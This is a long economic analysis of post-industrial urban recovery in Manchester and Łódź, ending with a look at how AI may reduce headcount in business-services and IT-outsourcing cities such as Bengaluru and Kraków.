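Manchester declined more gradually than Pittsburgh, and central government paid for much of what its council did, so it never faced a bankruptcy like Detroit's. Its population fell from about 766,000 in 1931 to little more than 400,000 in 1991. Between 1961 and 1983 it lost roughly 150,000 manufacturing jobs. The docks in neighbouring Salford closed in 1982. *Multipliers from a Major Public Sector Relocation* (Nathan, Overman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the docks lost more than 25,000 jobs in the 1970s and 1980s.

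The city of Manchester is one of ten boroughs in Greater Manchester, which also includes Salford and old mill towns such as Oldham and Rochdale. Greater Manchester had about 2.73 million people in 1971, 2.48 million in 2001 and 2.87 million in 2021. Its population grew 5 percent over those 50 years, while England's grew by more than 20 percent. Employment has probably lagged too, so Greater Manchester would be unlikely to count as recovered if measured from 1970. The case for a recovery rests on what has happened since about 2000, and especially since 2015.

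Manchester began to change direction in 1987, when its Labour council, after years of fighting the Conservative government, decided to work with it and with private developers.

### Rebuilding the centre

The council wanted to fill the centre with offices, flats and people. Economists call the expected benefit agglomeration, meaning that firms and workers become more productive when many of them are close together. A law firm in a large centre can quickly find a specialist in shipping contracts. A graduate who dislikes one employer can join another without moving house. Trams and buses let more workers reach the centre, and flats put some of them within walking distance.

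Estimates for rich countries commonly imply that doubling a place's density raises output per worker by only 2 to 5 percent. British cities outside London may gain even less. *UK-Wide Growth and Development* (McCann and Ortega-Argilés, 2026) cites research that found few if any such advantages in them. A report described in City AM's *Booming Manchester outshines ‘stagnant’ London* attributes this to poor transport, weak skills and sparse housing. Poor transport makes a city smaller in effect, because employers in the centre have fewer workers to recruit from.

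One of the first projects was in Hulme, just south of the centre, where the council had built huge crescents of concrete flats in the early 1970s. The flats were damp and hard to heat, and families soon left. From 1992 the government provided £37.5 million to help replace them with ordinary streets. The first tram line also opened in 1992. It cost about £145 million and ran through the centre to connect suburban railways on either side.

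In June 1996 an IRA bomb wrecked much of the shopping district and injured more than 200 people. Insurers put the damage at about £700 million. The council used the reconstruction to open new streets and a public square, and most of the work was complete by the end of 1999. For the 2002 Commonwealth Games, the national lottery and the council paid for a £112 million stadium on derelict industrial land in the east of the city. Manchester City football club later took over the stadium.

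The ten councils also own nearly two-thirds of the company that runs Manchester Airport. The airport opened a £172 million second runway in 2001 and now has more international routes than any other British airport outside London. Since 2015 a £300 million fund has lent government money to housebuilders and lent it again as they repaid. The fund has helped build more than 11,000 homes, mostly in and around the city centre. McCann and Ortega-Argilés put the centre's population at 550 in the early 1990s and close to 100,000 now, although the second figure probably covers a larger area.

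The government abolished Greater Manchester's elected county council in 1986, but the ten boroughs kept working together. In 2011 they formed a combined authority, a joint body with legal powers over areas such as transport. In November 2014 the authority signed the first devolution deal outside London, gaining more control over transport, housing and skills in return for accepting an elected mayor. Andy Burnham became mayor in 2017 and brought the buses under public control in stages between 2023 and January 2025. He became prime minister in July 2026 (Norman, 2026, *UK economy grew unexpectedly after Burnham took over as Prime Minister*), which helps explain why economists have published so much about Manchester this year.

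### The BBC's move to Salford

Researchers have studied the BBC's arrival more closely than any other step. Between April 2011 and June 2012 the broadcaster moved 1,699 staff to MediaCity, a development on the old Salford docks. Of these, 1,061 came from London and 638 from its existing Manchester office. It also hired 583 people, and by 2020 it employed about 4,000 there.

To estimate what would have happened to Salford without the BBC, Nathan and colleagues built a "synthetic Salford", a weighted average of other local authorities. They couldn't use a city that narrowly lost the competition, because the BBC seems never to have considered anywhere outside Greater Manchester. They chose the weights so that the average matched Salford's numbers of firms and jobs as closely as possible in the years before the move. The estimated effect is the gap between Salford and the synthetic Salford after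 the move.

By this estimate, each BBC job brought an average of 0.33 other creative-industry jobs to Salford between 2012 and 2017, rising to 0.55 by 2017, or about 2,000 jobs. Salford gained more than 220 other creative businesses, mostly new firms and firms that moved in, and average wages rose slightly. The economists found no significant effect on total employment, though a few thousand jobs would be hard to detect in a city region with more than a million.

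The method works well for a single event, but it can't separate the BBC's effect from that of other changes at the docks, including the tram extension and better public spaces that the developer paid for. The BBC favoured Greater Manchester because the area already had many creative firms, so the same move might do less for a city without them.

Centre for Cities, a research group, counted 4,600 more jobs at MediaCity in 2016 than in 2011, but about 1,200 of them were at organizations that had moved from elsewhere in Greater Manchester, including the BBC's own local office. Centre for Cities judged MediaCity's contribution to the wider city region "fairly small". The count has no comparison group, and Nathan and colleagues think it covers too small an area to capture the full effect. They also cite a third study, by Tom Forth, which compared changes across commuting areas and found that sales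 per worker rose in publishing and broadcasting.

The studies broadly agree that the BBC helped build a media district but did much less for Greater Manchester as a whole. Even the later multiplier of 0.55 is far below the 2.5 that What Works Growth reports for highly skilled jobs, though the 0.55 figure covers only creative jobs, not those in cafés and shops.

### How much productivity has grown

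The Resolution Foundation's *A tale of two cities* (2023) described Greater Manchester's economic performance as weak. Later official figures suggest a marked improvement. Output per job rose from about 62 percent of London's in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023, according to *Developing local capability for economic growth* (2026) by the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, a committee that advises the British government. The council calls this the first time a large British city had closed some of the gap with London.

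The city of Manchester has also moved ahead of its peers. Du, Yuan and Coyle (2026), in *The Manchester Model*, compare it with nine other large cities outside London, including Liverpool, Leeds and Birmingham. In 2023 its output per hour was £44.77, 15 percent above their average, compared with 4 percent above in 2015. But output per hour in Greater Manchester as a whole was still 5 percent below the national average in 2023, compared with 10.5 percent below in 2004.

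Some of the improvement isn't real. The figures for both output and hours worked appear to contain errors, as Paul Swinney explains in Economics Observatory's *Have the UK’s northern cities really experienced a productivity miracle?* Swinney traced the output error to one suburban neighbourhood of Trafford, where official data show 21,000 new legal and accounting jobs but satellite pictures show no buildings that could hold them. Centre for Cities found that total recorded hours fell by 2 percent while jobs and output grew, apparently because the surveys missed many self-employed people.

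| Change between 2019 and 2023, after inflation | |
|---|---|
| Greater Manchester output per hour, official figure | 14% |
| Without Trafford's legal and accounting growth | 12% |
| Also correcting the hours of the self-employed | 9% |
| United Kingdom output per hour | 3% |
| Greater Manchester median pay | 1% |

Even the corrected figure is three times the national one. Swinney is still sceptical, because pay should have risen if workers were producing so much more. Peck, Spencer and Westwood (2026), in *Is Greater Manchester growing significantly?*, agree about the Trafford error and call the weak growth in pay a puzzle. But they point to other signs of a strong economy. Demand for office space grew faster in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2025 than in any other large urban area except Bristol. Firms' willingness to pay for offices is better evidence of a strong economy than construction,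 because developers can misjudge a market.

Comparisons with Liverpool need particular care. Marketing Stockport's *Greater Manchester leads UK in productivity improvements* reports that productivity grew 31 percent between 2004 and 2023, against less than 10 percent in Merseyside. The Office for National Statistics later found a fault in some of its inflation-adjusted local figures and advised people not to use them, in a notice added to *Regional and subregional labour productivity, UK* (2025). The comparison by Du and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't adjust for inflation.

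Population figures are more reliable, and they also show Manchester ahead. The city's population grew by 9.7 percent between the 2011 and 2021 censuses, compared with 8.0 percent in Leeds, 7.7 percent in London, 6.7 percent in Birmingham, 4.2 percent in Liverpool and 0.7 percent in Sheffield. Employment in Greater Manchester has also grown faster than the national average since 2016, according to the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council.

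Output per hour in the North West, the region that includes Greater Manchester, grew by 1.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, according to the latest official figures, reported in *London output per hour stays 28.2% above UK average but stalls* (Financial News, 2026). That was the fastest growth of any region, compared with 0.8 percent nationally and zero in London. The previous edition of the figures had put the North West at 2.4 percent a year up to 2023. The statisticians changed their methods between editions, so it isn't clear whether growth slowed or the earlier figure was too high.

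### Did local government cause the growth?

A city can grow quickly because its industries are growing quickly nationwide. To test for this, the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council used a shift-share calculation, estimating how much Greater Manchester's output would have grown if each of its industries had matched its national growth rate. The estimate for 2016 to 2023 was just under 40 percent, before adjusting for inflation, and the estimate for the West Midlands, the city region around Birmingham, was about the same. Actual growth was 16.7 percentage points above the estimate in Greater Manchester and 8.3 points below it in the West Midlands.

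National growth in services therefore doesn't explain why Greater Manchester did better, although it helps explain why British city centres in general filled up again. Something local made a difference, but the extra 16.7 points include every local influence, from the airport to the football clubs, and perhaps some of the Trafford error.

Density probably explains little of the productivity gain. Greater Manchester's output per job rose from 62 to 70 percent of London's, a relative gain of about 13 percent. If each doubling of density adds 4 percent, Greater Manchester would have needed to become about eight times as dense in seven years to achieve this through density alone. Trams and flats may have helped in other ways, such as by attracting graduates. The share of the city's residents with a qualification above school level rose from 29 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2023, close to the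 national 47 percent. But growth can also raise the graduate share, as it may have done in Pittsburgh.

McCann and Ortega-Argilés write that Manchester's form of government has "almost certainly been a key contributor" to its success. The West Midlands casts doubt on that view, because it elected its first mayor on the same day as Greater Manchester in 2017, and in 2023 the government offered the two regions the most advanced devolution deals in England, yet the West Midlands fell further behind London. The timing also casts doubt on it, since Greater Manchester began to catch up in about 2016, before it had a mayor, and the last buses came under public control after most of the measured growth had taken place.

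Supporters of the Manchester model reply that it never depended mainly on formal powers. The Productivity Institute's *What Does the Evidence Say About Devolution and UK Productivity?* notes that local leaders built most of the model before they had any such powers, through decades of cooperation between councils, universities and businesses. Richard Leese led the city council for 25 years, and Howard Bernstein was its chief executive for 19. The supporters' argument is plausible and fits the contrast with the West Midlands, where the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council thinks coordination is still developing. It also suggests that giving another city the same powers may not produce the same growth.

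Between 2013 and 2025, foreign companies announced 659 projects to set up or expand operations in Manchester, with about 43,000 jobs, according to Du and colleagues. Birmingham, which has twice as many residents, attracted 388 and Leeds 251. Manchester's stable local leadership, airport and universities may have helped, but the researchers say their data can't identify which mattered most.

Students and public money also contributed. Education output in Greater Manchester grew by 38 percent between 2015 and 2023, compared with 21 percent nationally. National rules on tuition fees and visas influenced that growth, but Leeds and Liverpool had the same rules. Most of the big projects also relied on national money. Part of the council's contribution was to keep winning that money and spend it on a consistent plan for 30 years. There is no good way to separate the effect of the plan from that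 of the money.

### Oldham, Rochdale and the cost of a flat

Critics say the growth has benefited towers in the city centre but not the old mill towns. Seven of the ten boroughs have below-average productivity for the country. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, found that strong growth had not raised earnings across the region, as Alencar reports in *'Good growth in every postcode'?* (2026).

Peck and colleagues found, however, that median pay after inflation grew fastest between 2015 and 2024 in outer boroughs, particularly Oldham, Rochdale and Tameside. In the city of Manchester, it grew by less than the national 5.9 percent. They dispute the idea that growth in the centre harms other areas, noting that most of the highest-income neighbourhoods are in the outer parts of the region.

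That reply is only partly convincing. Many of the richest outer neighbourhoods are long-established southern suburbs, which are far from Oldham and have a different history. Swinney also found that recent pay growth in Greater Manchester was among the lowest-paid workers, probably because the government raised the minimum wage. A higher minimum wage raises pay most in towns with many low-paid workers, so Oldham's gains may owe little to the offices in central Manchester. Household income per head rose in only five of the ten boroughs between 2015 and 2023. It grew by 6.2 percent in the city of Manchester, one of the largest increases in the country.

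Burnham has argued that growth needs to spread further, and the combined authority has begun to direct more of its housing and development money to places outside the centre. Swinney objects that there may be less growth to spread than the mayor believed.

Housing costs are a related complaint. Manchester, Salford and Trafford now have the highest private rents for the size of the home outside southern England. In the council's defence, it has helped to build thousands of flats, without which rents would presumably be even higher. High rents are also a sign that people want to live there, but that demand does little for a cleaner or care worker whose pay has barely risen.

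Greater Manchester's productivity is still far below London's. Lyon produces about 80 percent as much per worker as Paris, and if Greater Manchester did as well relative to London, national productivity would rise by 0.7 percent.

### Office work and AI

The fastest-growing parts of Greater Manchester's economy are those where people mostly work at computers. Output in information and communication, which includes software and broadcasting, grew by 115 percent between 2015 and 2023, compared with 62 percent nationally. Output in professional, scientific and technical work grew by 61 percent, compared with 19 percent nationally, but that category includes the doubtful figures for legal and accounting work in Trafford.

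Jobs have shifted less than output. The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council tracks a group of industries that includes finance, software, business services, the creative industries and some advanced manufacturing. Excluding law and accounting, the group's share of Greater Manchester's jobs rose from 19.8 percent in 2016 to 21.2 percent in 2022. If total employment grew by 10 percent in those years, these industries supplied about a third of the additional jobs; if it grew by 5 percent, they supplied about half.

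These are also among the jobs that AI could affect most. The Department for Education's *The Impact of AI on UK Jobs and Training* (2023) compared what AI could do with the abilities each occupation requires. It found the highest exposure in professional and clerical work, especially in finance, law and business management, and put management consultants near the top. It did not predict how many jobs would disappear. London and the South East were the most exposed regions because they had the most professional jobs. Greater Manchester's exposure has therefore probably risen as its mix of jobs has become more like London's.

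## Łódź: foreign investment, EU money and business services

Łódź lost its industry much faster than Pittsburgh, Detroit or Manchester. Factory jobs fell from 171,000 in 1990 to 77,800 in 1992, according to Sieroń's *Łódź. Transformacja gospodarcza miasta po 1989 roku* (2021), a history written for a Polish free-market think tank. Total employment fell from 304,000 to 219,000 in the same two years.

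The city lost about 93,000 factory jobs but only 85,000 jobs overall. Employment outside the factories grew slightly, probably because shops and services had been scarce under communism and thousands of private ones opened as soon as the law allowed.

Registered unemployment in the city reached 21.3 percent in 1993. *Recovering economy of a region in transition* (Markowski and Marszał, 1999) puts the figure higher, at a quarter, and fDi Intelligence's *How Łódź came back from the brink* puts it at nearly 30 percent. Even the official rate may have been too high, because many people worked off the books. By one estimate, 60,000 residents earned part of their living from two huge clothing markets outside the city.

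| | Then | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 854,000 in 1988 | 642,530 in June 2025 |
| Unemployment rate | 21.3% in 1993 | 5.5% in November 2025 |
| Average pay, compared with the average for Poland's five largest cities | 79% in 1994 | 88% in 2018 |

The recent population and unemployment figures come from *The Strength of Cities* (2026), a report that the property company Knight Frank produced with the city council. Measured from 1988, Łódź has almost certainly failed the employment test of recovery, since it has lost a quarter of its people while Poland's population has hardly changed, but most people who want a job there now have one.

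### Why the mills failed

The mills lost their main foreign customers, their state subsidies and their protection from imports at about the same time, and accounts differ on which loss did the most damage. XYZ.pl emphasizes competition from cheaper Asian cloth, while fDi Intelligence puts the loss of Soviet-bloc customers first.

The dates support the second view. More than half the factory jobs had gone by 1992, nine years before China joined the World Trade Organization and 13 years before rich countries removed their last quotas on textile imports. Asian competition played some part early on. *Socio-economic changes in Lodz* (Cudny, 2012) notes that Russian buyers switched to suppliers in China and other European countries. But cheap imports probably did the most damage to the firms that had survived the first collapse.

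Poltex, the largest mill, sent 60 to 70 percent of its output east in the 1980s. Estimates for the whole area range from 14 percent of the province's output going to the communist trading bloc to a third of the city's output going to the Soviet Union alone. The industry could still sell its goods when it had eastern customers. Polish clothing production grew again from 1992 until 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia hit the small traders who carried Polish clothes across the border in suitcases.

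Sieroń tries to separate the loss of those customers from the effects of market reform by comparing Poland with Finland, which also lost its Soviet trade but already had a market economy. Finnish output fell by 9.7 percent and Polish output by 17.3 percent, so he suggests that the Soviet collapse may explain more than half of Poland's fall. That estimate is probably too high, because Finland had a severe banking crisis at the same time.

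The mills were also in poor shape. In the 1970s, the director Andrzej Wajda could film a novel about nineteenth-century Łódź in working mills whose machines dated from the end of that century. The factories were built for long production runs. An Italian mill would weave 300 metres of a pattern, while a Łódź mill wove kilometres, which suited Soviet buyers but few others. A banker who worked on rescuing state companies in the 1990s recalls that even those with some chance of survival needed 93 percent of their debts written off.

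The workers could produce far more than the old system required. One entrepreneur who ran a workshop of about 30 people in the early 1990s found that each seamstress made fewer than 20 garments a day. After he introduced piece rates, the average rose above 100 within a week, though he had assumed that 40 would be almost impossible.

Sieroń concludes that communism ruined Łódź and that the market reforms only exposed the damage. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister who designed those reforms, wrote the foreword, so the account is hardly neutral. Sieroń explains convincingly why the mills had to shrink, but less convincingly why they had to shrink in two years. Manchester's cotton industry shrank over several decades, which gave many workers time to retire or find other work.

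The Polish government slowed the decline of other industries. It spent nearly 230 billion zlotys on coal mining and coal power between 1990 and 2016, and ran four restructuring programmes for coal and three for steel. It had none for textiles, perhaps because the workers, most of them women, had less bargaining power than miners or shipbuilders. The main concession to Łódź was longer unemployment benefits.

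Sieroń suggests that the lack of aid may have helped. Since 2000, output per person in the Łódź region has overtaken that of West Pomerania, which had subsidized shipyards, and moved closer to that of coal-mining Silesia. This is weak evidence because the comparison starts ten years after the collapse, and because the Łódź region includes one of Europe's largest coal-fired power stations, at Bełchatów, which has little to do with the city's recovery.

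### Small firms came first

Industrial output in the province began to rise in 1993 and unemployment began to fall in 1994, before the tax zone, the EU money or the big foreign factories. The first recovery came from very small businesses. The number of firms run by individuals rose from about 45,000 in 1989 to 74,000 in 1991, and the number of people working in them rose from 76,000 to 144,000.

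Łódź fits poorly with Chinitz's argument that large companies leave a city without entrepreneurs. Firms with more than 1,000 workers had employed 55 percent of the province's workforce, yet in 1994 Łódź had 81 individually owned businesses per 1,000 residents, compared with 49 nationally. One explanation is that private craft workshops had survived under communism, so some people already knew how to run a business. The founder of one fashion company had started in 1981, when the law limited her to three employees. Many others probably started businesses because they had no other way to earn a living.

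The recovery didn't last. Unemployment rose again between 2000 and 2003, and fell sharply only after Poland joined the European Union in 2004.

### Tax relief and foreign factories

The Łódź Special Economic Zone, founded in 1997, is a collection of sites where investors can get relief from income tax. Under the rules Poland adopted to comply with EU law, a company pays no income tax on profits from its new plant until the tax it has saved reaches a ceiling:

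maximum tax saved = aid rate × eligible cost

The eligible cost is either the investment itself or two years of wages for the new staff. The aid rate depends on how poor the region is. For large companies in the Łódź region, it was 50 percent from 2007 and 35 percent from 2014. A company that spent 100 million zlotys on a factory at the lower rate could save up to 35 million in tax. With corporate tax at 19 percent, it would need about 184 million zlotys of taxable profit to use the full amount.

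A plant that never makes a profit therefore costs the government nothing in lost tax. But the relief is worth most to companies that expect large profits, and they may have invested without it. Large companies have to keep the investment in place for only five years. In 2018 Poland extended the relief to investors anywhere in the country, so Łódź lost much of whatever advantage the zone had given it.

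The zone attracted the computer maker Dell, the razor maker Gillette, and the appliance makers Bosch-Siemens and Indesit, but these factories brought far fewer jobs than the mills had provided. Cudny reports that Dell, Bosch-Siemens, Gillette and Atlas, a Polish maker of building materials, invested $783 million and together employed about 7,000 people, which is about $112,000 per job. The two largest mills, Poltex and Uniontex, had employed more than 25,000.

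In 2009 the European Commission also approved €54.5 million in direct state aid for Dell's Łódź plant, which was expected to employ up to 3,000 people. The aid would come to about €18,000 per job if Dell created them all. But Dell was moving production from Limerick in Ireland, where it cut about 1,900 jobs, and the EU then contributed €14.8 million to help the workers Dell laid off there. Łódź gained from the move, but Europe as a whole gained much less.

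### Did the zones work?

The most detailed evaluation of Poland's zones is *The effects of special economic zones on employment and investment* (2017), by Ciżkowicz and colleagues. Using data on Polish counties from 2003 to 2012, they estimated that every 100 jobs in the zones were associated with 72 more jobs outside the zones in the same county and 137 more in neighbouring counties.

That implies a multiplier of about 2.1, several times the 0.3 to 0.8 that Bartik and Sotherland consider realistic for the United States. Some of the difference could be real, because Polish unemployment was close to 20 percent in 2003 and new factories could hire without taking many workers from other firms.

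But the government often added land to a zone because an investor already wanted to build there. A county that had just got a motorway might also gain zone factories and other employers at the same time, and both could be wrongly attributed to the zone. The estimated effect on investment was smaller. Each zloty invested inside a zone added about one zloty to total investment, with no sign that it attracted more outside the zone.

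In *The impact of investments in special economic zones on regional development* (2018), Ambroziak and Hartwell found that the same policy mainly benefited the least developed counties. The zones seem to have made less difference in places like Łódź, a large, central city with universities. Łódź might have attracted many of its factories even without them, since it offered cheap labour within reach of Germany.

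### The factories that left

In September 2024 the Turkish appliance maker Beko announced that it would close its factories in Łódź, formerly owned by Indesit. Eurofound's *Beko, Closure in Poland* (2024) puts job losses in Łódź and Wrocław at up to 1,800 by April 2025. Beko blamed weak demand and several years of losses. Workers suspected that the company had shifted costs from other factories onto the Polish ones to justify closing them, according to IndustriALL's *Solidarity with workers of Beko in Wrocław and Łódź, Poland*. The unions agreed a severance package in November 2024.

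The Swiss-Swedish engineering company ABB announced in May 2024 that it would close a plant in Aleksandrów Łódzki, just outside the city, cutting 400 jobs. Eurofound reports that the work was moving to China. The Indesit plants had provided work for some 20 years, so these two closures don't mean that the policy of attracting factories failed. But Łódź won many of its factories because it was cheaper than western Europe, and other places can now offer the same advantage.

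Beko and ABB kept offices in Łódź, and in early 2025 the industry association still listed both among the companies with business-services centres there.

### EU money and red-brick factories

In 1990 Łódź province treated only 5 percent of the sewage and industrial waste water that needed treatment, compared with 67 percent nationally. EU funds later helped pay for a treatment plant, sewers, roads and tram lines. A lack of sewers would deter many investors, even though sewers are rarely the reason they choose a city.

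The most visible EU-funded projects, the underground Łódź Fabryczna railway station and EC1, are next to each other in the centre. The railway station opened in 2016 and cost nearly 1.8 billion zlotys. In early 2026 trains could still enter it only from the east, because the tunnel that will link it to the western side of the city was under construction. EC1, the city's first power station, now houses a planetarium and a science centre. These projects have improved a run-down district, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many jobs they brought.

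Manufaktura, the best-known conversion, was a private project. Mieczysław Michalski wanted to keep the whole Poltex site, about 27 hectares, together. In the 1990s most people thought a big mill could be saved only by selling it in pieces, and he spent years looking for a buyer. The French developer Apsys turned the site into a shopping and entertainment centre that opened in 2006, ten years after the plans were ready.

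Manufaktura has about 3,000 jobs, according to Cudny. Most of them depend on local shoppers, so the centre brings less money into the city than the mill did, and it probably took some of its trade from other shops in Łódź. It has improved the city's appearance and reputation more than its economic base.

### Why people kept leaving

Between 1988 and 2006 the population of Łódź fell by 11 percent. Poznań's fell by 4 percent and Wrocław's by less than 1 percent, while Warsaw and Kraków grew. Łódź's suburbs did not absorb much of its loss, as Detroit's did. More than 62,000 people left the city between 1989 and 2002, and only about 12,000 people moved into its suburbs, some of them from elsewhere.

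Part of the population decline has little to do with recent jobs. The mills had drawn in young women for decades, so when the mills closed, Łódź had an unusually old and female population. It had about 120 women for every 100 men, and far more deaths than births. Many of the young adults who left Łódź in the 1990s had their children elsewhere, as did many who left Pittsburgh.

Low pay has also encouraged people to leave, especially with Warsaw only about 130 kilometres away. In 2018 the average wage in Łódź was still 12 percent below the average for the five largest cities, including Łódź, and probably closer to 15 percent below the average for the other four. Low wages also attracted foreign employers, so the city has had trouble closing the gap without losing its main appeal to them.

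### Office work for foreign companies

A business-services centre is an office that handles accounting, personnel, customer support or IT for a company's operations in other countries. The Indian company Infosys opened one in Łódź in 2007, and the Nordic bank Nordea followed in 2010. ABSL, the industry's trade association, counted 32,600 jobs in 134 centres in the city in early 2025 (*Business Services Sector in Poland 2025*). That is about a third of the number of factory jobs Łódź lost between 1990 and 1992.

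Knight Frank gives a higher figure for 2026, 35,000 jobs, but in only 107 centres, so it may be using a different definition. ABSL had forecast 33,700 jobs for the same date. *Business services sector sets the development path for Polish economy*, ABSL's announcement of its 2026 findings, puts national employment at about half a million and describes it as stabilizing. ABSL's national forecast was close to that figure, so its forecast for Łódź is probably not far off either.

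The city had much of what these companies wanted. It has about 70,000 students. In ABSL's 2025 survey, managers ranked it first among seven Polish cities for wages, office rents, the supply of modern offices and cooperation with universities, though it wasn't in the top three for skilled staff. Employers also faced less competition for workers than in Warsaw. A founder of mBank, an internet bank that started in Łódź in 2000, recalls choosing the city partly because there were no rivals nearby for trained staff to move to.

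Graduates contributed to growth differently in Łódź than in Pittsburgh, where research grants and hospitals brought in the money. Łódź has had a university since 1945, but the large service centres arrived more than 15 years after the mills failed. The city's graduates became an advantage once foreign companies could easily send office work to Poland.

### What AI could do to the replacement

Business services partly replaced textiles in Łódź, and this work is now among the most exposed to AI. More of it is routine in Łódź than in Poland as a whole. Outsourcing firms, which run standard processes for other companies, provide 25 percent of the jobs in the city's business service centres, compared with 17 percent nationally, according to ABSL. No other Polish city with more than 10,000 such jobs has as high a share. IT centres provide another 31 percent of the jobs in Łódź's centres.

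The centres that answered ABSL's survey had automated 22.4 percent of their processes on average, and most expected to pass 50 percent within five years. If Łódź followed that path and each remaining process needed as many people as before, the share of work that people do would fall from 77.6 to 50 percent. The city's centres would then need 36 percent fewer people, or about 11,600, to do the same amount of work. To keep everyone employed, the work would have to grow by 55 percent over those five years, or about 9 percent a year.

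With the two local multipliers from the imaginary machinery city, 0.5 and 1.59, the total loss would be between 17,000 and 30,000 jobs. That would be serious, but much smaller and slower than the loss of 85,000 jobs between 1990 and 1992.

The calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Companies tend to automate the easiest processes first, so automating the rest may save less labour. The survey also covered all automation, much of which is older than generative AI. Managers said AI had so far improved productivity only a little and hadn't reduced costs. But they answered in early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

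Employment in the city's business services centres grew by about 4 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, while the centres were automating work. ABSL argues that the remaining work is becoming harder to automate, because 59 percent of it now takes at least six months to learn. That may protect some jobs, but how long people take to learn a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. AI is already good at programming, for example, which takes people years to learn.

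### Redundancies so far

Nordea, which employs about 3,000 people in Łódź, has announced three rounds of redundancies in 2026. The first, in January, covered 105 people in Łódź, Warsaw and Katowice. Another 43 people lost their jobs in June, and in September the bank's Łódź branch announced 32 more redundancies, according to WP Finanse's *Gigant po raz trzeci zwalnia grupowo w Łodzi* (2026). The three rounds cover 180 people in total, about 3 percent of Nordea's staff in Poland.

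Nordea attributes the earlier cuts to a new stage of its strategy and hasn't publicly blamed AI. One employee expects much larger cuts in early 2027, when at least 30 percent of the Polish staff who check customers' identities and risks may lose their jobs. The bank would abolish some of that work and move the rest back to its head office. A company can move office work more easily than a factory because office work needs little machinery.

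Other employers in the area are cutting jobs too. In June 2026, companies in Łódź and the surrounding region had plans that put more than 700 jobs at risk (Wiązowska, 2026, *Fala zwolnień w jednym mieście. Nawet 700 osób może stracić pracę*). These companies included manufacturers, builders and logistics firms as well as IT and business-services firms, so AI can't be the main cause of all the cuts. Interia Biznes' *Fala zwolnień grupowych przetoczyła się przez Polskę* (2026) reports that 19,600 people across Poland lost their jobs in group redundancies in the first ten months of 2026. In September, the regions around Warsaw, Kraków and Wrocław had the most planned redundancies, and Nordea was the only employer in the Łódź region to announce any.

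The office market is also weak. In early 2026 nearly 20 percent of the city's office space was empty, and developers weren't building more. But vacancy was even higher in Wrocław and Katowice, and working from home probably explains much of it.

AI may reduce graduate hiring before it causes redundancies, because a company that needs fewer people can hire fewer graduates. Poland Insight's *The End of Simple Processes*, which summarizes a recruitment firm's 2026 salary report, says that automation is already reducing large-scale hiring in Polish service centres, and ABSL reports that the share of junior jobs is falling. Łódź produces more than 14,000 graduates a year. If its service centres stop hiring them, many will move to Warsaw or abroad and won't appear in the redundancy figures.

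## Cities that live on IT services, and what AI is doing to them

Business services partly replaced the mills in Łódź. Bengaluru, Manila and Kraków depend on them far more than Łódź does. In Kraków, nearly half of corporate-sector employees work in business services, according to XYZ's *Layoffs test Kraków’s status as a business services hub*. None of the three cities has lost jobs nearly as fast as Pittsburgh did in the early 1980s or Łódź did after 1990. But large employers in India and Poland now hire fewer beginners than they did a few years ago.

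### Selling hours

Indian IT companies have traditionally charged foreign clients by the hour for their staff's work. Suppose a company charges $25 an hour for a programmer who works 1,800 hours a year. The client pays $45,000, much less than an American programmer would cost. If the programmer is a recent graduate in Bengaluru, the company might pay $5,000 of that in salary. The rest covers managers, offices, training, sales staff abroad, programmers between projects, and profit.

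The company earns its widest profit margin on beginners, so it puts a few experienced engineers in charge of many juniors. Every year it must hire new graduates to replace juniors who leave or are promoted. Call centres and accounting offices work similarly. Junior work also tends to be the most routine, which makes it the easiest to hand to AI.

Under an hourly contract, a tool that halves the hours also halves the bill. If the contract instead sets a fixed price for a finished result, the company keeps the saving until the client negotiates a lower price.

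Much of the work in India now takes place in global capability centres, offices that foreign companies own and run for their own technology and business work. The industry association Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 of them in the year to March 2024, with about 1.9 million staff. These centres have no outside clients, so their size depends on the parent company's budget. When an American bank moves work from Infosys to its own centre elsewhere in Bengaluru, Infosys's revenue falls, possibly without any loss to the city.

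Salaries from abroad also pay for flats, taxis, restaurants, cooks and cleaners. Nasscom, the industry's trade body, and the research firm Crisil concluded in a 2007 study that each IT job supported four others across India. The government of Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, claims about 1.2 million IT jobs and 3.1 million others that depend on them, or 2.6 for each IT job. American estimates range from 0.7 to 4.9 other jobs for each high-tech job.

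The multiplier may well be higher in India than in the United States, because an Indian software engineer earns many times what a cook or driver does. Many people in badly paid informal work could also fill new jobs without leaving other employers short of workers. But Karnataka's figure looks too high. If 40 percent of Bengaluru's roughly 14 million people work, the city has about 5.6 million jobs. If most of the jobs that depend on IT were also in the city, IT would directly or indirectly account for three-quarters of its jobs.

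On the same assumption, IT itself provides about a fifth of the jobs in Bengaluru. The share in Hyderabad is probably similar. Telangana's state government counted about 946,000 IT workers in the year to March 2024, nearly all of them in Hyderabad, which has roughly 11 million people. IT's share of total pay must be much larger in both cities.

The tax revenue at risk is harder to measure. India's national government collects income tax and passes part of it to the states, mainly according to population and need. Software exports are free of sales tax. So if IT employment fell, Karnataka would lose revenue mostly because people would spend less and buy fewer cars and flats.

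### When AI reduces headcount

As of late 2026, AI agents can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write, test and debug code, answer routine customer questions and process invoices. Somebody still has to decide what to build, and to check the result because the agents make mistakes.

The effect on jobs depends on more than how much of the work AI can do. The number of people a company employs follows from an identity:

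headcount = revenue ÷ revenue per worker

AI lets each worker complete more work, but clients know this and demand lower prices, which may lead them to order more. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff and revenue of $500 million, or $50,000 per worker. If AI raises each worker's output by 50 percent and the price of each piece of work falls by 30 percent, revenue per worker becomes $50,000 × 1.5 × 0.7, or $52,500.

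| Extra work that clients order | Revenue | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350 million | 6,667 |
| 20% | $420 million | 8,000 |
| 50% | $525 million | 10,000 |
| 80% | $630 million | 12,000 |

Headcount holds steady only if the volume of work grows as fast as output per worker. If clients ordered 45 percent more work, revenue would rise by 1.5 percent, but the company would still need 333 fewer people.

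Headcount can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. In a weak economy clients order less work, so fewer workers are needed even though each produces as much as before. If a client moves an office from Kraków to Bengaluru, Kraków loses jobs even though the total amount of work stays the same.

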